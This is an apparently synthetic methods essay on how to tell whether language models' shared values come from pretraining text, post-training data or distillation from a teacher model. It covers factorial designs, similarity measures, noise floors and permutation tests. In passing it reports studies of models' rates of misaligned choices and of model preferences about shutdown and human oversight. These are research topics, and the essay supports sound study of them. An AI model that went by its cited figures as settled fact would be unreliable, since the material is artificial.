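# How to Test Whether Language Models Share Values Because of Pretraining, Post-Training or Distillation

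## Similar values in different models and the training stages that could cause them

Companies train large language models to act as assistants, and people ask these assistants for advice about jobs, marriages, money and politics. The advice expresses values. For example, advising a user to put family before a promotion implies that family matters more. Researchers measure these priorities by asking many models questions about values, and they have found that models from competing companies often give similar answers.

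*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, multiple-choice questions built from Reddit posts in which people ask for advice. Each model's choices were used to score it on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. The scores of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 means the same pattern of priorities. Among 47 American participants, the pairwise correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the difference arises because the human scores are less precise, since each person answered about 107 scenarios while most of the models answered 15,000 questions in five wordings each. But noise alone is unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79 between two people with the same values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that twenty models, ten of them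 Chinese, all answered two values surveys more like American people than like Chinese people.

The agreement has limits. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. On more than 70,000 of them, most of the twelve models tested diverged substantially. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth. They built the scenarios to be hard, so the models could still have nearly identical averages over everyday dilemmas. An explanation has to account for both the large overlap in values and the differences between developers.

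Similar scores from two finished models do not show why the models share values. They may have learned from the same websites, their developers may have written similar instructions for them, or one may have learned from the other's answers. Developers publish little about their training data, which is why Haslett and colleagues call their own account of the causes speculation. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change a model's values. New fine-tuning data may be enough to change values that came from earlier fine-tuning, but values from web text may partly survive it, and values copied from another model may return whenever the developer trains on that model's outputs again.

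### What a value profile is

A model's *value profile* is a vector, or ordered list, of its scores on a fixed set of value questions. For example, the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, includes a question on how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Haslett and colleagues gave each model this question and 18 similar ones, told it to reply with only a number, repeated the survey 20 times and averaged the replies to each question. If a model averaged 8 for divorce, 3 for the death penalty and 7 for casual sex, its value profile on these three questions would be (8, 3, 7).

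Now take a second model with the profile (6, 1, 5). It is two points stricter about everything, yet it orders and spaces the three actions in the same way. The usual measure of similarity, the Pearson correlation, subtracts each model's own average before comparing:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two models' scores on question $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The two profiles above give $r = 1$ even though the models' scores differ on every question. A third model with scores (3, 8, 4) gives $r = -1$ against both. A correlation near 1 means that two models have the same relative priorities, but it does not show whether one is stricter overall.

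Researchers also fill the vector in other ways. In the Reddit scenarios of Huang and colleagues, each of the four options stands for a different value, and a value's score is the share of times the model picks its option. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* builds a ranking from forced choices, such as which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. The Center presents every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option, then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one score per person.

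How similar models' values appear depends on the test. The ten models that matched almost perfectly on the Reddit scenarios agreed less on a standard 40-item questionnaire, where Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. The models' questionnaire scores correlated weakly with their own scenario scores, at 0.32 on average, so two studies that both report "similar values" may be measuring different things.

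### How each training stage could change a profile

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains a network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and the result is a *base model*. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released all of the models' training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge (a step called midtraining), and finally long documents. A base model continues text and has had no training to act as an assistant. If a researcher asks it the divorce question, the probability it assigns to each number depends on how novels, advice columns and forum arguments treat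 divorce.

*Post-training* is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into a *chat model*. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. If the examples treat divorce as a private decision, the model's score of 8 might rise to 9. SFT also teaches the format of an answer, which alone could change a score by making the model give a number where the base model would have produced rambling text.

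In *preference optimization*, the developer supplies pairs of answers with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If the better answers are consistently less judgemental than the worse ones, the model may become less judgemental in general, including about divorce, even if no pair mentions it.

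In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The effect on values should depend on which answers are rewarded. Rewarding answers that people like could change a model's value profile much as training on preference pairs does. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for correct mathematics or working code and provide no direct signal about moral questions such as divorce.

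*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the *teacher*. Unlike the stages above, it is defined by the source of the training material, so a developer can do it at any point in the sequence. A student that imitates a teacher's advice on marriage could pick up the teacher's score for divorce as well as its prose style.

### Three candidate sources of shared values

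**Overlapping web text.** Developers need enormous amounts of text and take much of it from the same places. Ettinger and colleagues write that Olmo 3's pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English, and suggest that this could impose English speakers' values on models built anywhere. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences grow more alike with scale, and they hypothesize that pretraining data is the reason.

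There is experimental evidence that pretraining text can have such an effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several copies of one model, varying only the text about AI systems. Adding about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate at which the base model chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9%, and a large gap remained after all the copies had gone through identical post-training. This establishes the mechanism for one kind of content in an artificial amount, but not that ordinary web text makes different companies' models agree about divorce.

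If shared training text causes models to give similar answers, the effect must depend on more than word frequency. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, and "oak" made up 95% of all the trees they named. But of the answers the models gave in each category, their favourite was also the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories.

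**Similar instruction and preference data.** Most developers want an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and they write or buy training examples to match. Haslett and colleagues describe one way this could make models answer like Americans. Their moral questionnaire includes avoiding harm in a dimension called Care. American participants and the models rated Care above every other dimension, while Chinese participants rated it only average. Training for harmlessness would raise Care scores in any model, regardless of who built it. They doubt that this explains the World Values Survey results, where the models' answers were closer to those of Americans on matters such as casual sex.

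Developers also reuse one another's post-training data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations that the Allen Institute had assembled for Olmo 3. But post-training can also make models' values differ. Anthropic writes in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. So this explanation works only if developers' data is similar on the particular questions where their models agree.

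**A common teacher.** If several developers train on answers from the same strong model, their models could inherit its values without sharing any web text or human-written instructions. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on data distilled from GPT models, and a DeepSeek model has anecdotally been reported to identify itself as GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues point out that distillation doesn't explain why the teacher had those values. The values must have originally come from some model's web text or post-training data.

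### Where the sources overlap

These explanations overlap because the same training file can belong to more than one of them. Distillation usually happens during post-training. Developers increasingly use synthetic data at this stage to save labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When a stronger model wrote the example answers, SFT and distillation are the same procedure.

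A teacher model can be harder to spot in preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference set includes 125,000 pairs for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from those written by 23 open models. A study that counted the set as "the Allen Institute's post-training data" would miss that other models supplied both the responses and the judgements.

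Output from teacher models can also enter the training data before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, so even its base model was trained on text that resembles an assistant's work. Tice and colleagues used six existing models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to generate the synthetic documents for their experiment. People also publish chatbot output, which developers collect with the rest of the web. Parikh notes that models now train on web text increasingly written by models. A base model pretrained in 2026 may therefore have picked up some of an older chatbot's values even though its developer did not intend any distillation.

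A training stage can also bring out a tendency that an earlier stage created. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studies why a model gives such similar answers to open-ended requests, and argues that SFT mostly reveals and amplifies preferences already latent in the base model. Its evidence concerns metaphors, and values may behave differently, but the stage at which two models' answers become similar still may not be the stage that created the shared tendency.

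### Lineage and what each source predicts

A model's *lineage* is the chain of base models, training data and teacher models that produced it. Company names are a poor guide to lineage. For example, the Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model but pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch. Tülu 3 therefore shares a base model with Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, but its post-training is closer to that of Olmo 3, which follows the same sequence of stages.

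An invented family of five chat models illustrates the predictions. Suppose Base 1 and Base 2 were pretrained on separate collections of text, and three separate teams of people wrote the post-training sets X, Y and Z.

| Chat model | Base model | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Base 1 | Set X |
| Birch | Base 1 | Set Y |
| Cedar | Base 2 | Set X |
| Dogwood | Base 2 | Set Z |
| Elm | Base 2 | Answers written by Birch |

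If values come mainly from pretraining text, models with the same base should have similar profiles, so Ash should resemble Birch, and Cedar, Dogwood and Elm should resemble one another. If values come mainly from human-written post-training data, Ash and Cedar should be the closest pair despite their different bases, and Dogwood should not closely resemble any other model. If distillation passes on a teacher's values, Elm should resemble Birch and differ from Cedar and Dogwood, even though it shares a base with them.

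A resemblance between Birch and Elm also fits the view that post-training data determine values, because Birch's answers carry whatever Birch learned from Set Y. The answers may also carry traces of Base 1, so Elm might come to resemble Ash even though the two share neither a base model nor a training set. A researcher who did not know about Birch's role could easily attribute that resemblance to chance or to some universal tendency of language models.

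The five models might also all turn out equally similar. Comparing them can only explain why some pairs are more similar than others. If both text collections contain the same English-language forums, or if all three teams wrote examples of a polite and harmless assistant, the shared values will appear in every profile, and grouping the models by base or by training set won't reveal their source. The near-perfect correlations between real models look like this case. To find the source, researchers have to train some models with the suspected cause and others without it.

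## The ideal experiment and what it would measure

An experiment that fully separated the three sources of shared values would vary the web text, the post-training data and the teacher model independently. Nobody has run it on models the size of commercial assistants. Every real study carries out part of it and leaves the rest uncontrolled.

### The full design

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the causes under study. Suppose a researcher has three pretraining corpora, three post-training datasets, and two sources for the answers in those datasets (people or a teacher model). There are then 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, called *cells*. The researcher trains three models in each cell, for a total of 54 chat models. Each of the three has a different random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Differences among models in the same cell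 show how much value profiles vary by chance.

The teacher should answer the same prompts as the people, because otherwise a difference in values might come from a difference in topics. The corpora should contain no chatbot output, or even the models without a teacher will have learned from a chatbot. Each corpus also needs three base models pretrained separately with different random seeds, nine in all, because fine-tuning one base model three times captures only the randomness of fine-tuning.

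The researcher can then write each model's value profile as a sum:

$$v_{pqts} = \mu + a_p + b_q + c_t + \text{interactions} + \varepsilon_{pqts}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average profile of all 54 models. The terms $a_p$, $b_q$ and $c_t$ are the shifts from that average associated with corpus $p$, dataset $q$ and answer source $t$, and $\varepsilon_{pqts}$ is the part that varies with the seed $s$. To estimate $a_1$, the researcher averages the profiles of the 18 models pretrained on corpus 1 and subtracts $\mu$. Those 18 models received every dataset and both answer sources equally often, so the effects of dataset and answer source cancel.

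### Why nobody runs it at frontier scale

The obstacle to this experiment is having to pretrain nine models. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so nine would take about 180,000. Those models are small and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the largest Olmo 3 run used. A leading developer would have to repeat its most expensive procedure nine times and could not sell most of the resulting models.

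Even at small scale, researchers run few random seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs, because its 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), repeated seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons of this size.

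Researchers can still run parts of the design. Tice and colleagues' experiment covers the pretraining part, and they found that changing only the last 10% of base training captured most of the benefit of their added documents. A researcher could therefore branch several base models from one nearly finished checkpoint, using a fraction of the compute. However, this would test the effect of adding particular text late in training, and two developers' corpora may differ from the start.

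Another option is to take existing base models and vary the later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) calls pretraining on several corpora "costly and unrealistic". It instead fine-tunes each of two base models on each of two datasets with three seeds, a method it names cross-tuning. The base models differ in architecture as well as in training text, so an effect of the base model may not be an effect of the corpus. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers more of the grid, with several base models, several post-training paths, a distillation experiment and a check across seeds.

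The substitute that takes the least compute involves no new training. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used regression to relate the design choices behind 92 open base models to their benchmark performance. Researchers could use the same method to relate design choices to value profiles. But developers' choices are correlated, so a company that filters its web text heavily may also write careful post-training data, and regression can't reliably separate the effects of two choices that nearly always occur together.

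### Common shift and between-model difference

Whatever the design, a study can measure two different things. One is the *between-model difference* tied to a factor, such as the base model:

$$D_F = \bar{S}(\text{pairs that share } F) - \bar{S}(\text{pairs that do not share } F)$$

where $\bar{S}$ is average similarity. To isolate the factor, the pairs in both groups should differ in everything else. The other is the *common shift*, the similarity that a training stage adds to the whole set of models:

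$$C = \bar{S}(\text{after the stage}) - \bar{S}(\text{before the stage})$$

The between-model difference explains why some models are more alike than others, while the common shift explains why they are all alike, which is what needs explaining when models from competing companies correlate almost perfectly. A stage can have a large common shift and almost no between-model difference, or the reverse.

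The example below uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Unlike the Pearson correlation, it doesn't subtract each model's average, so its value depends on where the scale's zero is. The profiles (8, 3, 7) and (3, 8, 4) from the previous section have a correlation of −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.73 because all the scores are positive. If the scores are measured from 5.5, the midpoint of the 1–10 scale, the cosine similarity is also −1. Researchers who use cosine similarity should therefore subtract the midpoint from every score first.

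### A worked example

Take two base models whose value vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles: (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0. Post-training now adds the same vector to both, with length 2 and at right angles to each of them. The chat models are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and each has length √5, so their similarity is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

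The common shift is 0.8, and post-training caused all of it.

Real post-training datasets differ a little, so suppose there are two of them. Both add the large shared vector, and each also adds a small component of its own, with length 0.1 and at right angles to everything else. Fine-tuning both base models on both datasets gives four chat models, and each pair falls into one of these groups:

| Pair of chat models | Distance | Cosine similarity |
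|---|---|---|
| Same base, different datasets | 0.14 | 0.998 |
| Different bases, same dataset | 1.41 | 0.800 |
| Different bases, different datasets | 1.42 | 0.798 |

Any clustering method will group these models by base. The between-model difference is 0.998 − 0.798 = 0.200 for the base model and 0.800 − 0.798 = 0.002 for the dataset. An analysis of variance assigns 99% of the variation to the base model. The two base models had nothing in common before post-training, but a researcher who saw only these results might conclude that the models' values come from pretraining.

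The shared vector cancels when one profile is subtracted from another, so the two bases are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart both before and after post-training. In the factorial equation, the shared vector is part of $\mu$, and an analysis of variance divides up only the departures from $\mu$. Some studies subtract each question's average across all models before computing similarities, which also removes the shared vector. In the two-model version of this example, this turns a similarity of 0.8 into −1.

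Post-training could also make models alike by overwriting their differences, in which case the distance between them would shrink as their similarity rose. Reporting distance alongside similarity shows whether this happened.

In the opposite case, the similarity comes from pretraining. Suppose every developer uses the same web corpus, which gives every base model the same vector of length 2. Two post-training datasets then add vectors of length 1, at right angles to the first and to each other. The chat models again have a similarity of 0.8. They differ only in their post-training data, so the dataset explains all of the variance and pretraining explains none, even though the corpus causes all of the similarity. Without the corpus, the models' vectors would be at right angles. Post-training lowered their similarity from 1 to 0.8.

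This second case is harder to detect. A researcher can measure what post-training changed by questioning the base model and comparing its answers with those of the post-trained model. But pretraining starts from an untrained network, which produces random tokens and has no values to compare, so the only way to measure what a corpus contributes is to pretrain a model without it. At least one of the three corpora in the 54-model experiment therefore has to lack the suspected material, or the material's influence will be included in $\mu$.

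We can't distinguish the two cases by studying only finished models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in one space of ten values, and found that the models clustered in a small region at its edge. They attribute this clustering to alignment practices and may be right, but it is equally consistent with a shared corpus.

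### The two quantities in real models

The two quantities do differ in practice. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave self-description questionnaires to 67 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version. One scale, from 0 to 1, measured how far a model describes itself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things. Post-training produced a common shift on this scale, raising scores by 0.20 on average. Scores rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average score rose at all 11 organizations.

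The other scale measured how readily a model claims distress, flaws or risky ambitions. Scores rose by 0.04 on average, but changes in individual pairs ranged from −0.39 to +0.41 depending on the developer, so post-training mainly created differences between models on this scale. These are self-descriptions rather than moral priorities, but the results show that one training stage can make models more alike on some questions and less alike on others. A single figure for the effect of post-training on similarity would average these opposing effects.

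### The noise floor

Before interpreting either quantity, a researcher needs to know the *noise floor*, which is the variation when only the random seed or the prompt wording changes. It can be high for survey questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number, neither of which affects a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same data, which is 0.114.

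The answer options offered to a model can even create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found such a ranking when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so all 11 countries tied. If two models produce the same ranking without a neutral option, they may share a way of breaking ties rather than a value.

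Other evidence is more reassuring about comparisons between models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested twenty models on scenarios with two legitimate options. It varied the topic and the role the model played. For eleven of the models, it also varied the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

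That result helps estimates of the between-model difference more than estimates of the common shift. If a new wording makes every model more permissive by the same amount, the differences between models do not change. But if the wording changes between the "before" and "after" measurements, its effect looks exactly like a common shift. This is hard to avoid because base models and chat models need different prompts. When Plisiecki and colleagues tried a chat format on a base model, only about 5% of its answers were usable. They instead restricted base models to the numbers on the answer scale and questioned the chat models normally, and they acknowledge that their before-and-after figures combine the effects of post-training and this change of format.

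**Answering habits.** A model may favour high numbers whatever the question. Suppose it gives 8 out of 10 both to "divorce is justifiable" and to "divorce is wrong". Its real position is neutral, and it has a bias of 2.5 points above the midpoint of 5.5. Two models with this habit will have similar scores on any survey in which most statements point the same way. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two components as follows:

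$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimated trait, $\hat{b}$ the bias, $m$ the midpoint, and $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ the average answers to normal and reversed statements. People who score high on the normal statements tend to score low on the reversed ones. Across 20,993 people, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for each of five personality traits. Across 56 chat models, it was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that answering bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models were less biased but still showed some bias. The tests covered personality and risk-taking, so the share may be different for values. A researcher can measure that share by including a reversed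 version of each statement about values.

**Training seeds.** Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed of a 35-billion-parameter model altered accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe did, but all three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek. Since the seed's effect depends on what is measured, the noise floor has to be measured for value profiles rather than taken from an accuracy benchmark.

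Noise also lowers the measured similarity between models. A standard approximation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$$

where $\text{rel}_1$ and $\text{rel}_2$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning the share of their variation that is not noise. This can create a common shift out of nothing. On Plisiecki and colleagues' scale of distress and flaws, reliability was 0.62 for base models and 0.87 for chat models. If whole value profiles had the same reliabilities and the true similarity stayed at 0.80 throughout, the researcher would observe about 0.50 between base models and 0.70 between chat models. Post-training would seem to have added 0.20, when all it did was make the answers less noisy.

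Noise can also distort comparisons between models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared the preferences of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3, which share a base model, and found a correlation of only 0.05. But Hermes gave usable answers to just 37% of the prompts and correlated weakly with every other model, so its profile may have been mostly noise. We therefore can't conclude from the low correlation that the base model contributes nothing.

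### A baseline for unrelated pairs

In the worked example, two models with the same base have a similarity of 0.998, but models with neither base nor dataset in common still reach 0.798. The 0.998 is therefore weaker evidence for pretraining than it seems on its own. Every claim that related models are similar needs the similarity between unrelated models as a baseline.

A high baseline also limits the size of the effect a study can detect. On the Reddit scenarios described earlier, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, so sharing a base model could have added at most 0.01. To measure differences between models, a researcher needs harder questions on which unrelated models disagree, such as forced choices between two legitimate values. Those questions will understate how much the models have in common, so a study that measures both similarities and differences should report results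 for easy and hard questions separately.

A researcher also has to know how large a difference could arise by chance. One way to find out is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that state which model has which base, recomputes the difference many times, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. Another is to simulate data in which the effect is absent. Hung simulated studies in which prompt format had no influence on models' preferences, and the estimated influence still averaged 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real data gave 0.88, so prompt format did have an influence, but comparing 0.88 with zero instead of 0.28 would have exaggerated it.

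Pairs of models are not independent observations. Itzhak and colleagues' twelve controlled models form 66 pairs, but all twelve were built from only two base models. The comparisons can show convincingly that these two bases lead to different behaviour, but a sample of two bases is too small to establish that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning for language models in general.

### Interactions between stages

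The factorial equation is simplest when the effects are additive, meaning that a corpus changes values by the same amount whatever post-training follows. Tice and colleagues found a case where they are not. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. But after identical post-training, the model trained on those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without them, so the direction of the corpus's effect depended on whether it was measured before or after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

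Plisiecki and colleagues found that the relationship between model size and claims of distress and flaws differed between base and post-trained models. Size was almost unrelated to these claims among base models (a correlation of 0.11), but larger post-trained models tended to make fewer of them (−0.42). Researchers who studied only base models would have concluded that size doesn't matter.

To estimate an interaction between corpora and post-training datasets, a design needs at least two of each:

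$$I = (v_{11} - v_{21}) - (v_{12} - v_{22})$$

The first subscript is the corpus and the second is the dataset. If $I$ is no larger than the noise floor, the corpus has about the same effect under both datasets. A study with one post-training dataset can't calculate $I$, so its findings about pretraining may hold only for that dataset.

### Why percentage shares mislead

Studies often report results as shares, such as "pretraining explains 70% of the variance". These shares depend on how widely the researcher varied each factor, even if the mechanism by which models learn values stays the same. In the worked example, the base model explains 99% of the variance because the bases differ by components of length 1 and the datasets by components of length 0.1. If the datasets also differed by components of length 1, the split would be 50–50. If the two pretraining corpora were nearly identical,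 pretraining's share could fall to 1%.

The share of variance attributed to pretraining depends on which corpora are compared. Tice and colleagues lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% by removing most text about AI from the corpus, and from 45% to 9% by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. Both experiments vary the pretraining text, but the second would give pretraining a much larger share of the variance. Plisiecki and colleagues' estimate that a model's family explains 16–22% of the variation in its scores likewise depends on which open models existed, and a few unusual new families would change it. Effects are more informative when reported in the units of the survey, with an exact description of how the corpora or datasets differed.

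### How many answers and how many models

The instability of survey answers affects the sample size because it determines which kind of repetition is useful. If reversing the order of the answer options changes the average over 180 questions, the error won't be removed by adding another 180 questions in the same format or by asking each question a hundred times.

Hung's experiment puts numbers on this. He asked eight models, most of them released in 2026, about 15 outcomes for AI systems, such as shutdown and human oversight. He used five question formats, including forced choices and requests for an exchange rate, and asked everything five times. Five of the models gave complete enough data for the main analysis. From their answers he estimated how much of a model's profile would reappear with new formats and new repeats:

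$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{profile}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{profile}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{format}}}{n_f} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_f\, n_r}}$$

The variances were 0.028 for the stable profile, 0.196 for the part that changes with the format and 0.328 for the remaining noise, while $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of formats and repeats. One format asked once gives $G = 0.05$. The following table shows three ways to spend 25 answers per outcome:

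| Formats | Repeats per format | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

It would take about 38 formats with five repeats each to reach 0.80, a common standard for measurements used in decisions about individuals. The formats have to be truly different. Two of Hung's five correlated at 0.99, so they were in effect one format.

Ordinary moral questions may be more stable than questions about a model's own shutdown, and even Hung's outcomes varied greatly. Human oversight reached 0.89 on its own, while four outcomes, including weight deletion, showed no stable difference between models. Plisiecki and colleagues built 24-question scales for language models and obtained a correlation of 0.84 between versions that shared no wording. A small pilot is therefore worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*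 (2026) recommends using one to find where the variance comes from, then dividing the budget among questions, prompt variants and repeats accordingly. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis in advance, because a researcher could otherwise choose the format that gives the most striking result.

Asking more questions can't make up for training too few models. More answers give a more precise profile of one model, but they don't show whether another seed would have produced a different one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points would take about 11 seeds per condition, and an effect half that size about 40, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the effect. Careful studies typically use three seeds, which is enough to detect only effects well above the seed-to-seed variation, so a null result is weak evidence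 against smaller ones.

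## Comparing released models across developers

The easiest way to look for the source of shared values is to compare existing models, which requires no training. Developers have released hundreds of models with different base models, post-training data and teachers, so a researcher can question them and check whether related models give more similar answers. Hung put about 11,500 prompts to eight models in 102 minutes. The weakness of this design is that developers chose which base model received which post-training, and these choices tend to be correlated. For example, a company that pretrains its own base model usually also assembles its own post-training data.

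### From model histories to a regression

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the developer, the researcher first chooses a sample that includes developers who used several base models and base models that several developers used. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) started with the 500 most accurate models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They kept at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models, so that no one person's work would dominate, and ended up with 349.

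The next step is to record each model's base, post-training recipe, known teachers, size, score on a capability test and release date. "Unknown" needs a separate code from "none", especially for teachers. On a second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. If such a pair has a common ancestor, coding it as unrelated makes unrelated models look more alike than they are.

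The researcher then measures the similarity of every pair of value profiles and fits a regression such as

$$S_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_{ij} + \beta_2 P_{ij} + \beta_3 T_{ij} + \beta_4 |s_i - s_j| + \beta_5 (c_i + c_j) + \beta_6 c_i c_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of models $i$ and $j$. $B_{ij}$, $P_{ij}$ and $T_{ij}$ equal 1 if the two models share a base model, a post-training recipe or a teacher, and 0 if they don't. Size is $s$, capability is $c$, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. The regression includes both models' capability scores and their product because the hypothesis is that two *capable* models agree. A term for the difference in capability wouldn't test this, since two weak models have similar scores but may still disagree. The regression can include release date in the same way.

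Kim and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to factual errors. Their outcome was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Random guessing would produce a match 12.7% of the time. Two otherwise average models from different companies and with different architectures matched 39.8% of the time. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even with the other factors held constant.

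Most of the agreement above chance, about 27 points, was therefore present even in pairs that shared neither a company nor an architecture. The coefficients don't explain this part of the agreement, which is probably the larger part in value profiles too.

Related models may not agree more than unrelated ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models' errors in rough numerical estimates. After an adjustment for the size of the correct answer, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.60 to 0.69 across 105 pairs, and pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. Similar training text could produce this pattern, but so could questions that would mislead any model.

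### Six models give fifteen pairs but only six units

Six models form 15 pairs, and each model belongs to five of them. If one model answers erratically, all five of its similarities fall together. An ordinary regression treats the 15 similarities as independent, so its standard errors are too small and its p-values too low. The problem grows with the number of models. Kim and colleagues' 349 models formed 60,726 pairs, and the architecture coefficient of 0.076 had a standard error of 0.001. An effect that large may well survive a correction, but many studies of values have only ten or twenty models.

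The correction is a permutation test that shuffles labels among models rather than among pairs and leaves the table of similarities intact. Each model keeps all its similarities, so an erratic model still lowers five similarities in every shuffle. The real labelling counts as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value has a minimum above zero.

Suppose three of the six models have Base 1 and three have Base 2. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so permuting the models can't give a p-value below 0.1, which misses the conventional 0.05 however strong the pattern. Six pairs of models share a base and nine do not, so shuffling the labels of the pairs would allow 5,005 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.0002, but only ten of those arrangements correspond to a split of the models. With eight models in two equal groups, there are 35 possible splits and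 the minimum p-value is 0.029. With ten models, there are 126 splits and the minimum is 0.008.

Shuffling labels freely across all models also fails to separate causes that occur together, such as the base model and the developer. To test the effect of the base model with the developer held constant, the researcher should shuffle base labels only among models from the same developer. This works only if the sample includes some developers that used more than one base model.

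### Utility convergence

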